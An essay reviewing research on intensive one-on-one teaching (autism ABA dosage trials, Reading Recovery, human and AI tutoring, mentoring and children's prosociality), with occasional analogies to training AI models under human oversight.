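In 1987, Ivar Lovaas, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the study that made these programs famous. He gave 19 young autistic children about 40 hours a week of one-on-one treatment for at least two years. A comparison group of 19 children received ten hours a week or less. A second comparison group of 21 children, followed by a different research team, received no treatment from Lovaas's project.

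By about the age of seven, nine of the 19 children in the intensive group had an IQ in the normal range and had completed first grade in an ordinary class. Only one of the 40 comparison children had done so. The average IQ was 83 in the intensive group and 52 in the ten-hour group. This gap is about two standard deviations on the usual IQ scale, as large as the effect Bloom claimed for tutoring three years earlier.

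Lovaas assigned a child to the intensive group if enough therapists were free at the time, because he expected parents to protest random assignment. This is a better rule than letting parents choose, and the groups looked similar on most of what he measured beforehand. But with 19 children in a group, each child accounts for about five percentage points, so a few who would have progressed quickly anyway could have changed the main result substantially. Without random assignment, nobody can calculate how likely that was, and someone's judgment about a particular family could also have influenced who entered the intensive group.

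The groups differed in punishment as well as hours. Therapists in the intensive program punished some behavior with a loud "no" or a slap on the thigh. The ten-hour group mostly did not experience this. A place in an ordinary first-grade class also depends partly on what the school will accept and how hard the adults press for it.

Advice to give autistic children 20 to 40 hours of therapy a week nevertheless goes back to this study. Micheal Sandbank, an autism researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, described it to the medical news site Healio (2024) as remarkable for its time but flawed. The 40 hours was an average. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a defense of the field against its critics, notes that some children in Lovaas's study had more and some had much less.

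In 2000, Tristram Smith, Annette Groen and Jacqueline Wynn published a randomized trial of a similar program. They assigned 28 children to either about 25 hours of treatment a week or training for their parents. The treated children finished with IQs about 17 points higher, roughly half the gap Lovaas reported, but did no better in everyday skills.

Pooled results show the same shrinkage. *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about interventions for autism spectrum disorders?* reports an advantage of 0.76 SD in IQ and 0.69 SD in adaptive behavior (everyday skills such as dressing and dealing with other people). Those figures come from 203 children in five studies, only one of them randomized. *Effectiveness and experiences of early intensive behavioral and naturalistic developmental behavior interventions* includes only randomized trials and reports a gain in adaptive behavior of 0.31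 SD, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.59. The newer review also covers play-based programs, which may explain some of the difference.

An effect of 0.31 SD is slightly smaller than the average effect of tutoring, and it took many times the hours. Comparing the two is a little unfair, because it is harder to change how a child copes with daily life than to raise a reading test score. The children in the comparison groups had also often received a lot of help. In eight of the ten studies in *Intensive behavioural interventions based on applied behaviour analysis for young children*, they attended a school or nursery that used a mixture of methods.

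### Fifteen hours or twenty-five

Lovaas's study left open whether the number of hours made the difference. *A Multisite Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing the Effects of Intervention Intensity* (Rogers, Yoder and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 87 autistic toddlers, just under two years old on average, to either 15 or 25 hours a week of one-on-one treatment for 12 months. At each level, half the children had discrete trial teaching and half had the Early Start Denver Model, which works the teaching into play and daily routines. Staff delivered about 83 percent of the scheduled hours, or 12.4 and 20.8 hours a week. Over the 48 weeks of treatment, the totals were roughly 600 and 1,000 hours.

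All the groups improved in spoken communication, understanding of language, nonverbal ability and severity of autism. But neither the extra 400 hours nor the style of teaching made a detectable difference to any of these outcomes overall. At one of the three sites, autism severity fell further among children with more hours. The other two sites showed nothing similar, and an occasional result like this is to be expected by chance when a study checks several outcomes at several sites.

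The trial was small. The researchers had planned for 108 children but had two groups of about 43, and a simple comparison of groups that size has a standard error of roughly 0.2 SD. Testing each child repeatedly reduces that error somewhat, but the trial could still have missed a real benefit of 0.2 or 0.3 SD. It had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the children's progress the treatment caused. It also didn't test 40 hours, because no child received that many. Rogers and colleagues decline to conclude that 15 hours is enough, but they tell clinicians that the field has no high-quality evidence for 35 to 40 hours.

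For training AI models with intensive human oversight, the trial suggests that a learner who already gets a great deal of individual attention may gain little from more of it. But even the children in the lower-intensity group had 600 hours with a trained adult, so the trial doesn't show what developers would gain by going from a few hours of human time on a behavior to a few hundred.

### How the same studies give two answers

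The largest analysis of treatment amounts is consistent with the trial. In *Determining associations between intervention amount and outcomes for young autistic children*, Sandbank, Pustejovsky and colleagues (2024) analyzed 144 studies with 9,038 children. They measured amount as hours per day, length of the program in days, and total hours. They found no significant positive link between any of these measures and the size of the effect within behavioral, developmental, technology-based or naturalistic programs (the Denver model belongs to the last group). Their models adjusted for the children's ages, the study design, the kind of outcome and how close the outcome was to what the program had taught.

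Other researchers have found that more treatment is associated with better results. In 2010 Javier Virués-Ortega pooled 22 studies of ABA programs and found that those with more total hours had larger effects on language and everyday skills. The Council of Autism Service Providers' *Evidence About ABA Treatment for Young Children with Autism* presents a newer analysis by Sigmund Eldevik and colleagues, with data from more than 340 children. Average IQ rose by 11 points among children who had 5 to 12 hours a week, 15 among those who had 13 to 25, and 22 among those who had 26 to 40. The council represents organizations that sell these hours, so its reading of the evidence needs checking, but that doesn't justify ignoring the figures.

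The figures do have the same weakness as the comparison of sites in the Personalized Learning Initiative, because nobody assigned the hours at random. A clinic may, for example, add hours for a child who is responding well. *An evaluation of the effects of intensity and duration on outcomes* (Linstead, Dixon and colleagues, 2017) shares this weakness. It reports that among 1,468 children in ABA treatment, hours per month and months of treatment together accounted for 50 to 67 percent of the variation in how many learning objectives a child mastered. That is a very strong relationship, but a child who has more lessons also works on more objectives, so the count partly measures how much teaching took place. The analysis had no comparison group and did not account for age or ability, and some of the researchers worked for the Center for Autism and Related Disorders, whose treatment model the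 children followed.

Thomas Frazier and colleagues challenged Sandbank more seriously in a letter to the journal that reanalyzed the same data. The council quotes their finding of "consistently significant, positive, and clinically meaningful associations" between the amount of intervention and outcomes once the models included the children's IQs. According to Adams (2024), in *BCL11A-related intellectual developmental disorder; intervention dosage; gray-matter volume*, Frazier's group blamed biased sampling for Sandbank's conclusion, and Sandbank and a co-author replied that pooling data across different interventions was misleading.

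Both sides can be right about the arithmetic, and one reason is that differences in starting IQ can hide the effect of extra hours. Suppose that ten extra hours a week add 0.1 SD to a program's effect, and that ten extra points of starting IQ also add 0.1 SD. In one study, children with an average IQ of 70 get 10 hours a week. In another, children with an average IQ of 50 get 30 hours. The second group gains 0.2 SD from its extra hours and loses 0.2 SD because of its lower IQ, so the measured effects are identical and the extra hours appear to make no difference. An analyst who adjusts for IQ will find the 0.2 SD that the extra hours added.

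Pooling studies of different types of programs can make extra hours seem to help when they don't. Suppose one type takes 2 hours a week and produces an effect of 0.2 SD, another takes 25 hours and produces 0.5 SD, and extra hours add nothing within either type. A line fitted to all the studies would still slope upward, because the longer programs use a better method. Sandbank and colleagues therefore kept the types separate.

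Some evidence supports the IQ explanation. In *Cognitive Development in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, children with a lasting diagnosis who received more hours of treatment made slower cognitive progress, and the researchers suspected that clinicians had referred the more severely affected children for more hours. Becker's Behavioral Health's *More treatment hours may not yield autistic children's skills improvement* describes a similar pattern among 725 children in ABA therapy, where those with more hours had started with weaker everyday skills and improved more slowly. Data of this kind could easily hide a real benefit, so these results don't prove that therapy slows children down.

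The council adds that Sandbank's behavioral category mixed narrow programs, which teach one or two skills in a few hours, with comprehensive ones, which try to change a child's whole development. It counts only a third of the 48 behavioral studies as comprehensive. This is a fair point, since narrow tests can make short programs look more effective than they are, as they do in tutoring. Sandbank's adjustment for how closely the test matched the teaching corrects some of this, but perhaps not all.

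*Characterizing predictors of response to behavioral interventions for children with autism* (Chetcuti, Uljarevic and colleagues, 2025), which Frazier co-authored, has since analyzed 95 studies of 6,780 children. Results were stronger in programs that lasted longer and provided more total hours. They were also stronger for children who began with higher cognitive and language abilities, which supports Frazier's decision to adjust for IQ. The type of program made no significant difference, which weakens the worry about pooling.

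The observational evidence leans somewhat toward a benefit from more treatment, although the largest analysis goes against it. The one good randomized trial found almost no difference. The trial was small, but it deserves more weight, at least for the amounts of treatment it covered, because adjusting the observational results for IQ accounts for only one of the ways in which the children may have differed.

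### Skills that stay in the therapy room

A child may learn something thoroughly from one adult and fail to do it anywhere else. In 1973 Lovaas and colleagues followed up children from an earlier program and found that those who had gone back to institutions lost what they had learned, while those whose parents had learned the methods kept it.

In a 1975 study, Arnold Rincover and Robert Koegel taught ten autistic children to follow a simple instruction, then had a stranger give the same instruction in a different place. Four of the ten did not respond correctly, although in the therapy room they had looked no different from the children who understood. These four had learned to respond to an incidental cue in the lesson, such as a movement of the therapist's hand, rather than to the words. When the researchers reproduced the cue in the new place, the children responded correctly again.

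Trevor Stokes and Donald Baer reviewed the problem in their 1977 paper *An Implicit Technology of Generalization*. The most common approach they found was "train and hope", in which teachers teach a skill and then see whether it spreads to other situations. They argued that teachers should plan for the spread, and collected methods for doing so. A teacher can use many different examples, vary the wording and setting of lessons, bring objects from the child's ordinary surroundings into training, or make it hard for the child to predict when good behavior will be rewarded. Teachers can also choose skills that other people will naturally reward.

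A small change in teaching is sometimes enough to make a skill carry over to new people. In an experiment that Stokes, Baer and a colleague published in 1974, children with intellectual disabilities learned to wave in greeting to one trainer but usually didn't wave to anyone else, even after extra hours with that trainer. After a second trainer had taught them too, they greeted more than 20 members of staff who had taken no part. More recently, *The Impact of Early Intensive Behavioral and Developmental Interventions* describes a study of four children who had three hours a week of the Denver model for 12 weeks and whose new skills carried over to their mothers. A study of four children can't establish much, but three hours a week is far less than the forty of an intensive program.

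Constant help creates prompt dependence, in which a child waits for the adult's hint before acting because waiting has always brought help. Teachers counter this by reducing the help in steps, or by waiting a little longer each time before giving it. Michael Giangreco and colleagues saw a related problem in 1997 when they observed pupils with disabilities who had assistants in ordinary classrooms. The assistants stayed close almost all the time, which tended to make the pupils rely on adults and separate them from their classmates.

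These findings suggest that a model trained by a single devoted teacher might learn that teacher's habits, and that several teachers with varied cases might do better in the same total hours. But this is an inference from children whose condition makes it hard to generalize, and models can have the opposite problem, in which narrow training changes their behavior broadly.

### What autistic adults report

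Some autistic adults who had ABA as children describe it as harmful. Owen McGill and Anna Robinson interviewed ten of them for the paper *Recalling Hidden Harms*. Adults who give such accounts describe pressure to comply, and therapists who trained them to make eye contact or to stop flapping their hands, which many autistic people find calming. They also describe learning to hide their autistic traits, which researchers call masking or camouflaging, and how exhausting this is to keep up.

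The evidence on how common such harm is is poor. Henny Kupferstein's 2018 online survey of 460 people found that nearly half of those exposed to ABA met its threshold for post-traumatic stress symptoms. Critics objected that the respondents had selected themselves, the questions were leading, and no clinician had made a diagnosis. Interviews with ten people can show that some people have had an experience, but not how common it is. Most studies that link masking to poor mental health are one-time surveys, and they don't establish that therapy caused the masking.

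*Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* states that no data link any number of hours to harmful results, but researchers rarely looked for harm. When Kristen Bottema-Beutel and colleagues checked 150 reports of early autism interventions in 2021, only 11 mentioned adverse events. In *Advances in supporting development in autistic children and youth*, Penner, Zwaigenbaum and colleagues (2026) call for studies to include adverse events and the outcomes that autistic people consider important.

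Masking also affects what the trials measured, because a child who has stopped flapping looks improved to an assessor whether the urge has gone or the child is suppressing it. Anyone who rewards a model for appearing honest has the same difficulty telling whether it is honest or concealing dishonesty, although a model's concealment need not involve distress.

### Reading Recovery and the later tests

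Marie Clay developed Reading Recovery in New Zealand in the 1970s for the weakest readers in first grade. A specially trained teacher works with one child for 30 minutes every school day, usually for 12 to 20 weeks, or about 30 to 50 hours in all. Researchers have tested children again a few years after the program.

Henry May and colleagues evaluated the expansion of Reading Recovery across the United States in a randomized trial with 6,888 pupils. They randomly assigned eligible children either to have lessons in the first half of the year or to wait. By the end of that half, the tutored children were ahead of those still waiting by about 0.37 SD, measured against the spread of scores among all first graders. That is a very good result for a program of this size.

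The waiting children then became eligible for lessons too, so the trial could not measure long-term effects. To estimate these, May and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design. Schools gave the lessons to children who scored below a cutoff, so the study compared children just below it with children just above it, who should be very similar. By third and fourth grade, the former Reading Recovery pupils scored 0.19 to 0.43 SD lower on state reading tests than the comparison pupils.

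Defenders of the program object that the follow-up is missing most of the original children because the researchers could not obtain their later scores. If tutored children who did well were more likely to be missing than comparison children who did well, the lessons could look harmful even if they weren't. The design also depends on a correct estimate of how scores change near the cutoff. In contrast, a British follow-up by Jane Hurry and colleagues found that former Reading Recovery pupils got better exam results at 16 than similar children from other schools, though the schools offering the program weren't chosen at random.

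May has suggested two explanations for the negative effect, if it is real. The lessons may have taught habits, such as guessing a word from the picture or the sentence, that work on first-grade books but fail on harder ones. Or the children may have looked so much better after first grade that schools stopped helping them, while the comparison children continued to get support. The first explanation is more worrying for anyone training a model, because bad habits would raise the score on a test given at the end of training, just as good ones would.

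## Why does tutoring work?

Researchers have studied what makes tutoring work by recording sessions, counting what tutors and pupils do, and building computer programs that copy some of it. Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, reviewed this work in *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, a chapter for researchers who want people to teach robots and software agents. The chapter covers adults who know their subject and teach one learner at a time. VanLehn notes that many people find these tutors' behavior "surprisingly mundane".

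### An ordinary session

A tutoring session is a series of tasks. Pupils often bring them as homework; otherwise, the tutor tends to take them from a textbook rather than invent new ones. The tutor then takes charge of the session. In 1995, the psychologist Arthur Graesser and colleagues analyzed 72 one-hour sessions and found that the pupils never set the agenda.

Graesser's group also found a common pattern in how tutors handle questions that need an explanation. The tutor asks, for example, what happens when a computer boots up. The pupil gives a rough answer, and the tutor briefly says whether it is right. The two then improve the answer together through smaller questions, and the tutor finishes by asking whether the pupil understands. Novice tutors tend to give a short lecture instead of working through the answer with the pupil.

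The tutor learns little from the pupil's reply to that last question. In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues compared students who learned a lot with students who learned little. The good learners admitted a difficulty in 45 percent of their comments about their own understanding, but the poor learners did so in only 15 percent, so the students who most needed help were less likely to say they were having trouble.

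With longer problems, tutors adjust their help to what the pupil can do. If the pupil cannot start, the tutor works through the problem aloud. Once the pupil can do some of it, the tutor hands over the work, gives hints before difficult steps and comments on each attempt. As the pupil improves, the tutor withdraws this help, often starting with the hints.

One example comes from VanLehn's 2011 slides on computer tutors. In a basket of apples, 40 percent have worms and 25 percent are rotten, independently of each other, and a student must find the chance that an apple has a worm but no rot. When the student gets stuck, the tutor asks whether the event can be split into two simpler ones. The student splits it correctly but leaves out the "no" when writing the events in symbols. The tutor says "almost" and points to the word "rot". After the student corrects the mistake, the tutor asks which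 rule applies. The student can now multiply 0.40 by 0.75 to get 30 percent without having been given the answer.

Tutors respond to nearly every error, but they seldom say outright that the student is wrong. In one study, 95 percent of the errors that students didn't catch themselves led to some kind of corrective discussion. In Graesser's sessions, tutors directly acknowledged only 24 percent of errors. They prefer to pause or ask a question, which spares the student embarrassment and gives them a chance to find the mistake.

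Experienced tutors leave as much of the work as possible to the student. Novices explain more, and some prompt so heavily that students make fewer mistakes but learn less. A 2003 study by VanLehn and colleagues suggests why. Students seldom learned from a tutor's explanation unless they were already stuck, and even then only some of the time.

### What tutors seldom do

VanLehn found that tutors can ask how a pupil reached a wrong answer and then correct the cause, but rarely do. They usually know which correct ideas a pupil still lacks, but they rarely know what false beliefs the pupil holds or ask the questions that would reveal them. The case for training AI models with intensive human oversight is therefore based on a kind of tutoring that rarely happens.

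Tutors also make little use of information about their pupils' misconceptions. When researchers described these misconceptions to tutors, the tutors typically taught as before, with no better results. They taught the correct version again, which seems to be enough for most pupils. Tutors did change their teaching, and became more effective, when researchers told them which correct ideas their pupils had not yet mastered.

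Tutors also don't pick each task to suit the pupil. They follow a standard sequence from easy to difficult and move on after two or three correct answers. In the transcripts, they rarely use sophisticated strategies, such as leading a pupil from a wrong answer to an absurd conclusion. Pupils ask few questions, even though they are free to. In 28 hours of typed tutoring, medical students took the initiative 146 times, and more than a third of these were simple checks such as "right?", leaving about three real questions an hour. Praise may not help much. A review of hundreds of feedback experiments found that it slightly lowered performance, by 0.17 SD.

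Even knowing the student well doesn't seem to make tutoring more effective. Stephanie Siler and VanLehn compared tutors who worked with the same student for an extended period with tutors who rotated among students. The tutors who kept the same student had time to learn that student's strengths, weaknesses and preferences, but they were no more effective. This is evidence against the idea that a model needs one teacher who comes to know it well. However, the study concerned academic lessons, and a long relationship may matter more for teaching values.

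These findings weaken the proposal less than they might seem to. A person who marks down a flattering answer already knows why, and can explain it to the learner without diagnosing anything. Tutors' weakness at diagnosis matters when a learner behaves well for the wrong reason, like the autistic children who had learned to follow a movement of the therapist's hand.

### Feedback on answers and on steps

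According to VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, only two of the usual explanations for tutors' success have strong evidence: their hints keep the pupil's reasoning moving, and their feedback catches errors quickly. Computer tutors, including the more advanced kind called intelligent tutoring systems (ITS), can provide both. VanLehn therefore asked whether human tutors do better because they give feedback on smaller steps.

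The simplest tutoring programs mark only the final answer. Step-based programs give feedback on each line of the pupil's work, as the physics tutor Andes does by turning entries green or red. Some programs also discuss the reasoning between lines in typed dialogue. A human tutor can step in at any point. If a solution takes ten inferences, a pupil who hears only that the answer is wrong has to search all ten for the mistake, while a pupil who gets feedback after every second inference has only two to check. Feedback on a model's reasoning steps could narrow the search for errors in the same way.

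VanLehn averaged the results of experiments on each kind of tutoring. Compared with no tutoring, learning rose by 0.31 SD with feedback on answers (165 comparisons), 0.76 SD with feedback on steps (28), 0.40 SD with programs that gave finer feedback (26), and 0.79 SD with human tutors (10). VanLehn concluded that learning improves as feedback becomes finer, up to feedback on steps, and then levels off, a pattern called the interaction plateau. *Interaction plateau*, a page from the learning research center LearnLab, offers a reason for it. A good teacher places the steps close enough together that most students can eventually get from one to the next alone, so a tutor who can discuss the gaps adds nothing.

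The four averages are weak evidence for a plateau, because they come from different studies, with different students, subjects and tests. VanLehn also collected experiments that tested two kinds of tutoring against each other, and these often disagree with what the averages imply:

| Comparison | Gap implied by the four averages (SD) | Gap in direct comparisons (SD) | Number of direct comparisons |
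|---|---|---|---|
| Steps over answers | 0.45 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Finer feedback over answers | 0.09 | 0.32 | 6 |
| Finer feedback over steps | −0.36 | 0.16 | 11 |
| Human tutor over answers | 0.48 | −0.04 | 1 |
| Human tutor over steps | 0.03 | 0.21 | 10 |
| Human tutor over finer feedback | 0.39 | −0.12 | 5 |

In three of the six rows, the direct comparisons give the opposite result from the averages. For example, finer feedback looks much worse than feedback on steps in the averages, but it was slightly better when researchers compared the two directly.

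Differences between tests could produce errors of this size. *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors* (Olney, D'Mello and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which intelligent tutoring systems raised scores by 0.73 SD on tests written by researchers but by only 0.13 SD on standardized tests. The 0.60 SD difference is larger than the gap between feedback on answers and feedback on steps.

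The direct comparisons are more trustworthy, and they don't quite show a plateau. Human tutors beat step-based programs by an average of 0.21 SD, and VanLehn calls them only slightly more effective. Only three of the ten differences were statistically reliable, but some of the experiments were too small to detect a difference of that size. In a 1999 experiment that LearnLab describes, Frederick Reif and Lisa Scott had 15 physics students in each group. Human tutoring beat ordinary homework by 1.31 SD and a step-based program beat it by 1.01 SD, but with groups that small, the 0.30 SD gap between the two was not statistically significant.

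An advantage of 0.21 SD is also larger than the average effect of the biggest American tutoring programs (0.16 SD). The evidence fits a curve that flattens, but still rises a little, beyond feedback on steps. LearnLab concedes that none of the experiments it cites were designed to test the plateau.

The plateau is also meant to apply only to problems with several well-defined steps, which limits what we can infer from it about teaching values. *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) illustrates this with two essays. A program could check the argument of an essay on why the sky is blue, because experts can list the steps in advance, but it could help only with grammar and spelling in an essay on why the blues are popular, because nobody can anticipate the argument. Language models can now discuss either essay, but marking each step of a moral argument right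 or wrong still requires someone to decide what the right steps are.

### Asking or telling

If human tutors have an advantage, it could come from the conversation itself or from the content it covers. *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reports seven experiments that separated the two by holding the content constant. Students wrote short essays on physics questions, such as whether the earth exerts a force on the sun. When an essay missed a step or got one wrong, some students discussed the problem with a human tutor or a dialogue program, while others read a short text with the same explanation.

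In most of the experiments, students who talked with a tutor learned no more than those who wrote essays and read the explanations. In the first two experiments, all of these groups finished about 1 SD ahead of students who had only read a textbook. Conversation was much better than text in one clear exception, when students who had never taken college physics worked with material for students who had. Unlike the text, a tutor could put the material into terms a beginner understood.

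VanLehn and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier research. Tutoring usually beat reading or listening alone, but not reading combined with attempts to solve problems or answer questions. In one experiment, Michelene Chi and colleagues trained tutors to prompt students instead of lecturing. The students these tutors had taught before the training said little. Those they taught afterward did most of the talking but learned no more.

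Asking and telling at the right moments may matter more. In *The More the Merrier?*, Min Chi, VanLehn and Litman (2010) tested this with a physics program that chose at each step whether to ask the student for the next move or state it. They used reinforcement learning on records of earlier students to produce two sets of rules for this choice, one meant to increase learning and the other to be unhelpful. They then randomly assigned students to one of the two versions, and 57 finished.

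Both groups covered the same problems in the same time, about four and a half hours, and both versions of the tutor asked more often than they told. Students with the helpful rules scored 0.86 SD higher after adjustment for their earlier scores. The comparison exaggerates what good timing would add to ordinary tutoring, because the other group had rules designed to be poor. But it shows that two tutors can spend equal time on the same material and get very different results. Human tutors decide quickly whether to ask or tell and, as Chi and colleagues point out, don't always decide well. A plan to give a model more hours of human oversight would need a way to ensure that people use those hours well.

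### Four factors, and advice for teaching machines

VanLehn attributes the success of both human and computer tutors to four factors. One is engagement, meaning whether the student is working on the task at all. Students in laboratories nearly always are, but students in classrooms often lose focus, and VanLehn thinks engagement is arguably the most important factor in classroom success or failure.

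The pupil's stage of learning also matters, because help that suits a beginner can hold back someone who already understands. People first try to make sense of a new idea, then learn to handle unusual cases, and finally become fast and accurate.

The third factor is the type of activity. Michelene Chi ranks activities by how much pupils learn from them. Pupils learn least when they only listen or read, somewhat more when they highlight or copy, and more again when they produce something the lesson did not contain, such as an explanation in their own words. They learn most when they work with someone else and each person builds on the other's ideas. VanLehn thinks the ranking holds best while a pupil is still making sense of an idea, and that the more effective activities probably take longer.

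The last factor is feedback, which includes deciding when a pupil is ready to move on. Bloom's students gave this kind of feedback by making tutored pupils retake quizzes.

VanLehn presents the list as a personal summary, and no experiment has measured how much each factor contributes. Software can judge a pupil's stage from their answers, set a suitable activity and give feedback. VanLehn associates engagement especially with human tutors, and it is unclear whether a model has anything comparable.

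The chapter ends with advice for designers of machines that learn from human teachers. Designers can expect a person to begin with an explanation and should assume it will not be enough, although even experienced professors believe that a clear one will be. They can rely on people to notice errors in the machine's performance, but not to find out what caused them. VanLehn suggests that the machine invent its own test cases and use them to work out how to correct the errors people point out. It would also need to recognize polite criticism, since a tutor who pauses or asks a question may be signaling a mistake.

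If this holds for language models, people would do better to look for bad behavior than to guess at its causes. Developers can avoid the problem of politeness by asking for explicit ratings. The advice is harder to apply to values, because the tutors in these studies were good at spotting errors in subjects they knew well, such as physics, where answers are clearly right or wrong.

### What a human adds to a computer tutor

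Recent trials compare human tutors with tutoring software or add people to the software. Olney and colleagues tested Guru, a program that imitates expert tutors and teaches biology through spoken and typed dialogue. For nine weeks in 2011, 34 tenth graders alternated between Guru and human tutors who knew biology but had only a day's training in tutoring. On tests right after the sessions, pupils scored 0.50 SD higher on topics they had studied with Guru than on topics covered only in class, and 0.44 SD higher on topics they had studied with a human tutor. On a later test, the advantages were 0.45 SD for Guru and 0.47 SD for the human tutors. The study was small, and the human tutors taught pupils in groups while Guru taught them individually. A researcher also stayed in the room to keep the pupils on task, so Guru did not have to hold their attention by itself.

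*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a much larger trial, randomly assigned 2,383 adults to an hour with one of several AI tutors built on current language models, an hour with an expert human tutor, or an hour of unrelated videos. All took practice tests for the GRE, an American graduate school admission exam. The AI-tutored students improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or nearly two more correct answers out of 27. The human-tutored students improved by 0.58 points more than the AI-tutored ones, with a margin of error from 1.03 points less to 2.18 points more.

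That is close to a tie, although the researchers could not establish equivalence for the verbal test alone. No group practiced GRE questions without a tutor, so some of the gain may come from practice. The company Handshake AI funded the work. Northcutt and colleagues paid the participants and discarded sessions in which people made little effort. In this trial, human tutors had little or no advantage with adults who were already trying.

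Human tutors may have more to add in classrooms. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. Pupils who got a mathematics question wrong received either a prewritten hint or a typed conversation. The platform randomly assigned each conversation to a human tutor or LearnLM, an AI model adapted for teaching. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted and could change it before the pupil saw it.

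| After help with a wrong answer | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when retrying the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct on the first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Supervised LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points ahead of the human tutors on the next topic, but the plausible range is from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. There is clearer evidence that the human tutors' advantage over the hints shrank, from 26 points when pupils retried the same question to less than 5 points on a new topic.

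The supervising tutors approved 76.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters changed, and a later review found only five factual errors. Of their edits, 44.3 percent adjusted the pace, usually because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience, and another 19.5 percent changed the tone. So the tutors were mostly trying to keep pupils willing to continue. No group used LearnLM without supervision, so it is unknown whether this helped pupils learn. The LearnLM Team also gave the model an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer, so it did not have to make the diagnosis that human tutors rarely attempt. The team cautions that the results may not extend to subjects that depend on interpretation, such as history or literature.

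In two trials, people had the job of keeping pupils engaged. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 355 elementary school pupils in two districts to use an AI reading tutor either independently or in groups of two to five with a human. The humans were after-school staff in one district and middle school pupils in the other. They encouraged the children and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading.

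Pupils without human support had scheduled time for the program, but nearly half never used the program at all. Average use was about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, against a recommended 30. Human support added about one minute a week in the first district and four in the second, and pupils read 71 and 80 percent more stories, respectively, even though the sessions with humans set aside only half as much time for the program.

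Reading scores did not improve in either district. The extra use came to only about 22 minutes over the whole program in one district and 98 minutes in the other, so Robinson and colleagues could hardly have expected a measurable gain. The trials show that people can get children to use a program more, but not that the extra use leads to learning.

Some evidence suggests that adding human tutors to adaptive software can help pupils learn more. Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, followed 635 pupils at an American middle school. In the fall the pupils practiced mathematics with an adaptive program alone, and in the spring remote human tutors joined them. Among pupils near the middle of their grade, time on task rose by 25 percent, the number of skills mastered by 36 percent, and growth on a standardized test by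 61 percent. No group continued with the program alone in the spring, so something else that changed during the year could explain part of the improvement.

The school had tutors check in on pupils below the median for their grade, who each got about seven and a half minutes per session. Pupils above the median had to ask for help and got about one to three minutes. Pupils just below the median did not improve significantly more than those just above it, despite getting several times as much attention. The extra attention seemed to help pupils more the further behind they were, though Gurung and colleagues could not rule out chance.

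## Can intensive personal attention change a child's values?

Most of the trials so far tested what a child could do. Values have to be measured differently, because a child can know what is right without doing it, or do it in front of adults without caring about it.

Children know they should share equally years before they do it. Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris reported in 2013 that children as young as three said they should share stickers equally with another child, then kept most of them. Children did not share as they said they should until they were about seven or eight. In a 2012 study by Kristin Leimgruber and colleagues, five-year-olds gave more when the recipient could see them. The autistic adults who had learned to hide their traits had also behaved as adults wanted without wanting it themselves.

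In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody would find out. In one test, pupils marked their own papers after the researchers had secretly copied their answers. Children who cheated in one situation were often honest in another, and what they knew about right and wrong predicted their conduct only weakly.

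The most convincing sign that a child cares is a sacrifice that brings the child no reward, but researchers rarely observe one. The studies below relied on games with real prizes, parents' ratings, court records and choices that people made decades later, all of which are incomplete measures.

### A year with a mentor

The best trial of personal attention and values took place in Bonn and Cologne. In *The Formation of Prosociality* (2018, final version in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020), Kosse, Deckers and colleagues followed 590 children, mostly seven or eight years old, whose families had a low income, little education or a single parent. The researchers randomly chose 212 of them to be offered a mentor by the charity Balu und Du.

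The mentors were volunteers, mainly university students, and each spent an afternoon a week with one child for up to a year. The pairs cooked, went to the zoo or just talked. The mentors were meant to be a friend and an example, and were not asked to teach lessons about values. The average pair met 23 times, for about 92 hours in all, slightly more than pupils received in the most intensive of the original Saga tutoring studies.

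After the year ended, Kosse and colleagues measured the children's generosity, trust and everyday helpfulness. To measure generosity, they gave each child paper stars that could be exchanged for toys, and the child decided how many to give to another child he or she would never meet. In one game, the child chose between keeping two stars and giving one away. In two others, the child divided six stars. The other children were real, and charities passed the toys on to them. To measure trust, the researchers asked the children how far they agreed with three statements, such as "One can trust other people". Mothers rated how considerate and helpful their children were in everyday life. The researchers averaged the three measures into a single score for prosociality, a person's disposition to help and trust others.

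Children who were offered a mentor scored 0.27 SD higher on prosociality than the comparison group. Only 74 percent of them got one, mostly because there were too few mentors, so the estimated effect on children who did is larger, at 0.40 SD. Two years after the mentoring stopped, the children who had been offered a mentor were still 0.22 SD ahead. Children in every group had become more prosocial over those two years, by an average of 0.44 SD, so the remaining lead equals about one year of normal development.

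The effect looks modest when measured in stars. An earlier version of the paper, by Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2017), reports effects of 0.20 SD on generosity, 0.24 SD on trust and 0.11 SD on the mothers' ratings, though the last could easily be chance. The children gave away 39 percent of their stars on average, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so an effect of 0.20 SD is about three percentage points, or a fifth of a star out of six. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to evaluated programs, classes the effect on prosociality as small.

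Coaching is an unlikely explanation for the result, because the mentors did not know what the researchers would measure, the interviewers did not know which children had mentors, and nobody mentioned the mentoring during the interviews. But an adult ran the games, and the mother sat in the same room, though she and the child could not see each other. The stars therefore measure generosity toward a stranger with adults present, which is not quite the same as generosity in secret.

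The mothers' ratings come closest to measuring everyday behavior, and they changed least. Kosse and colleagues point out that parents' reports tend to be noisy, which is probably part of the reason. The children's behavior may also have changed more in a game with a stranger than at home with family.

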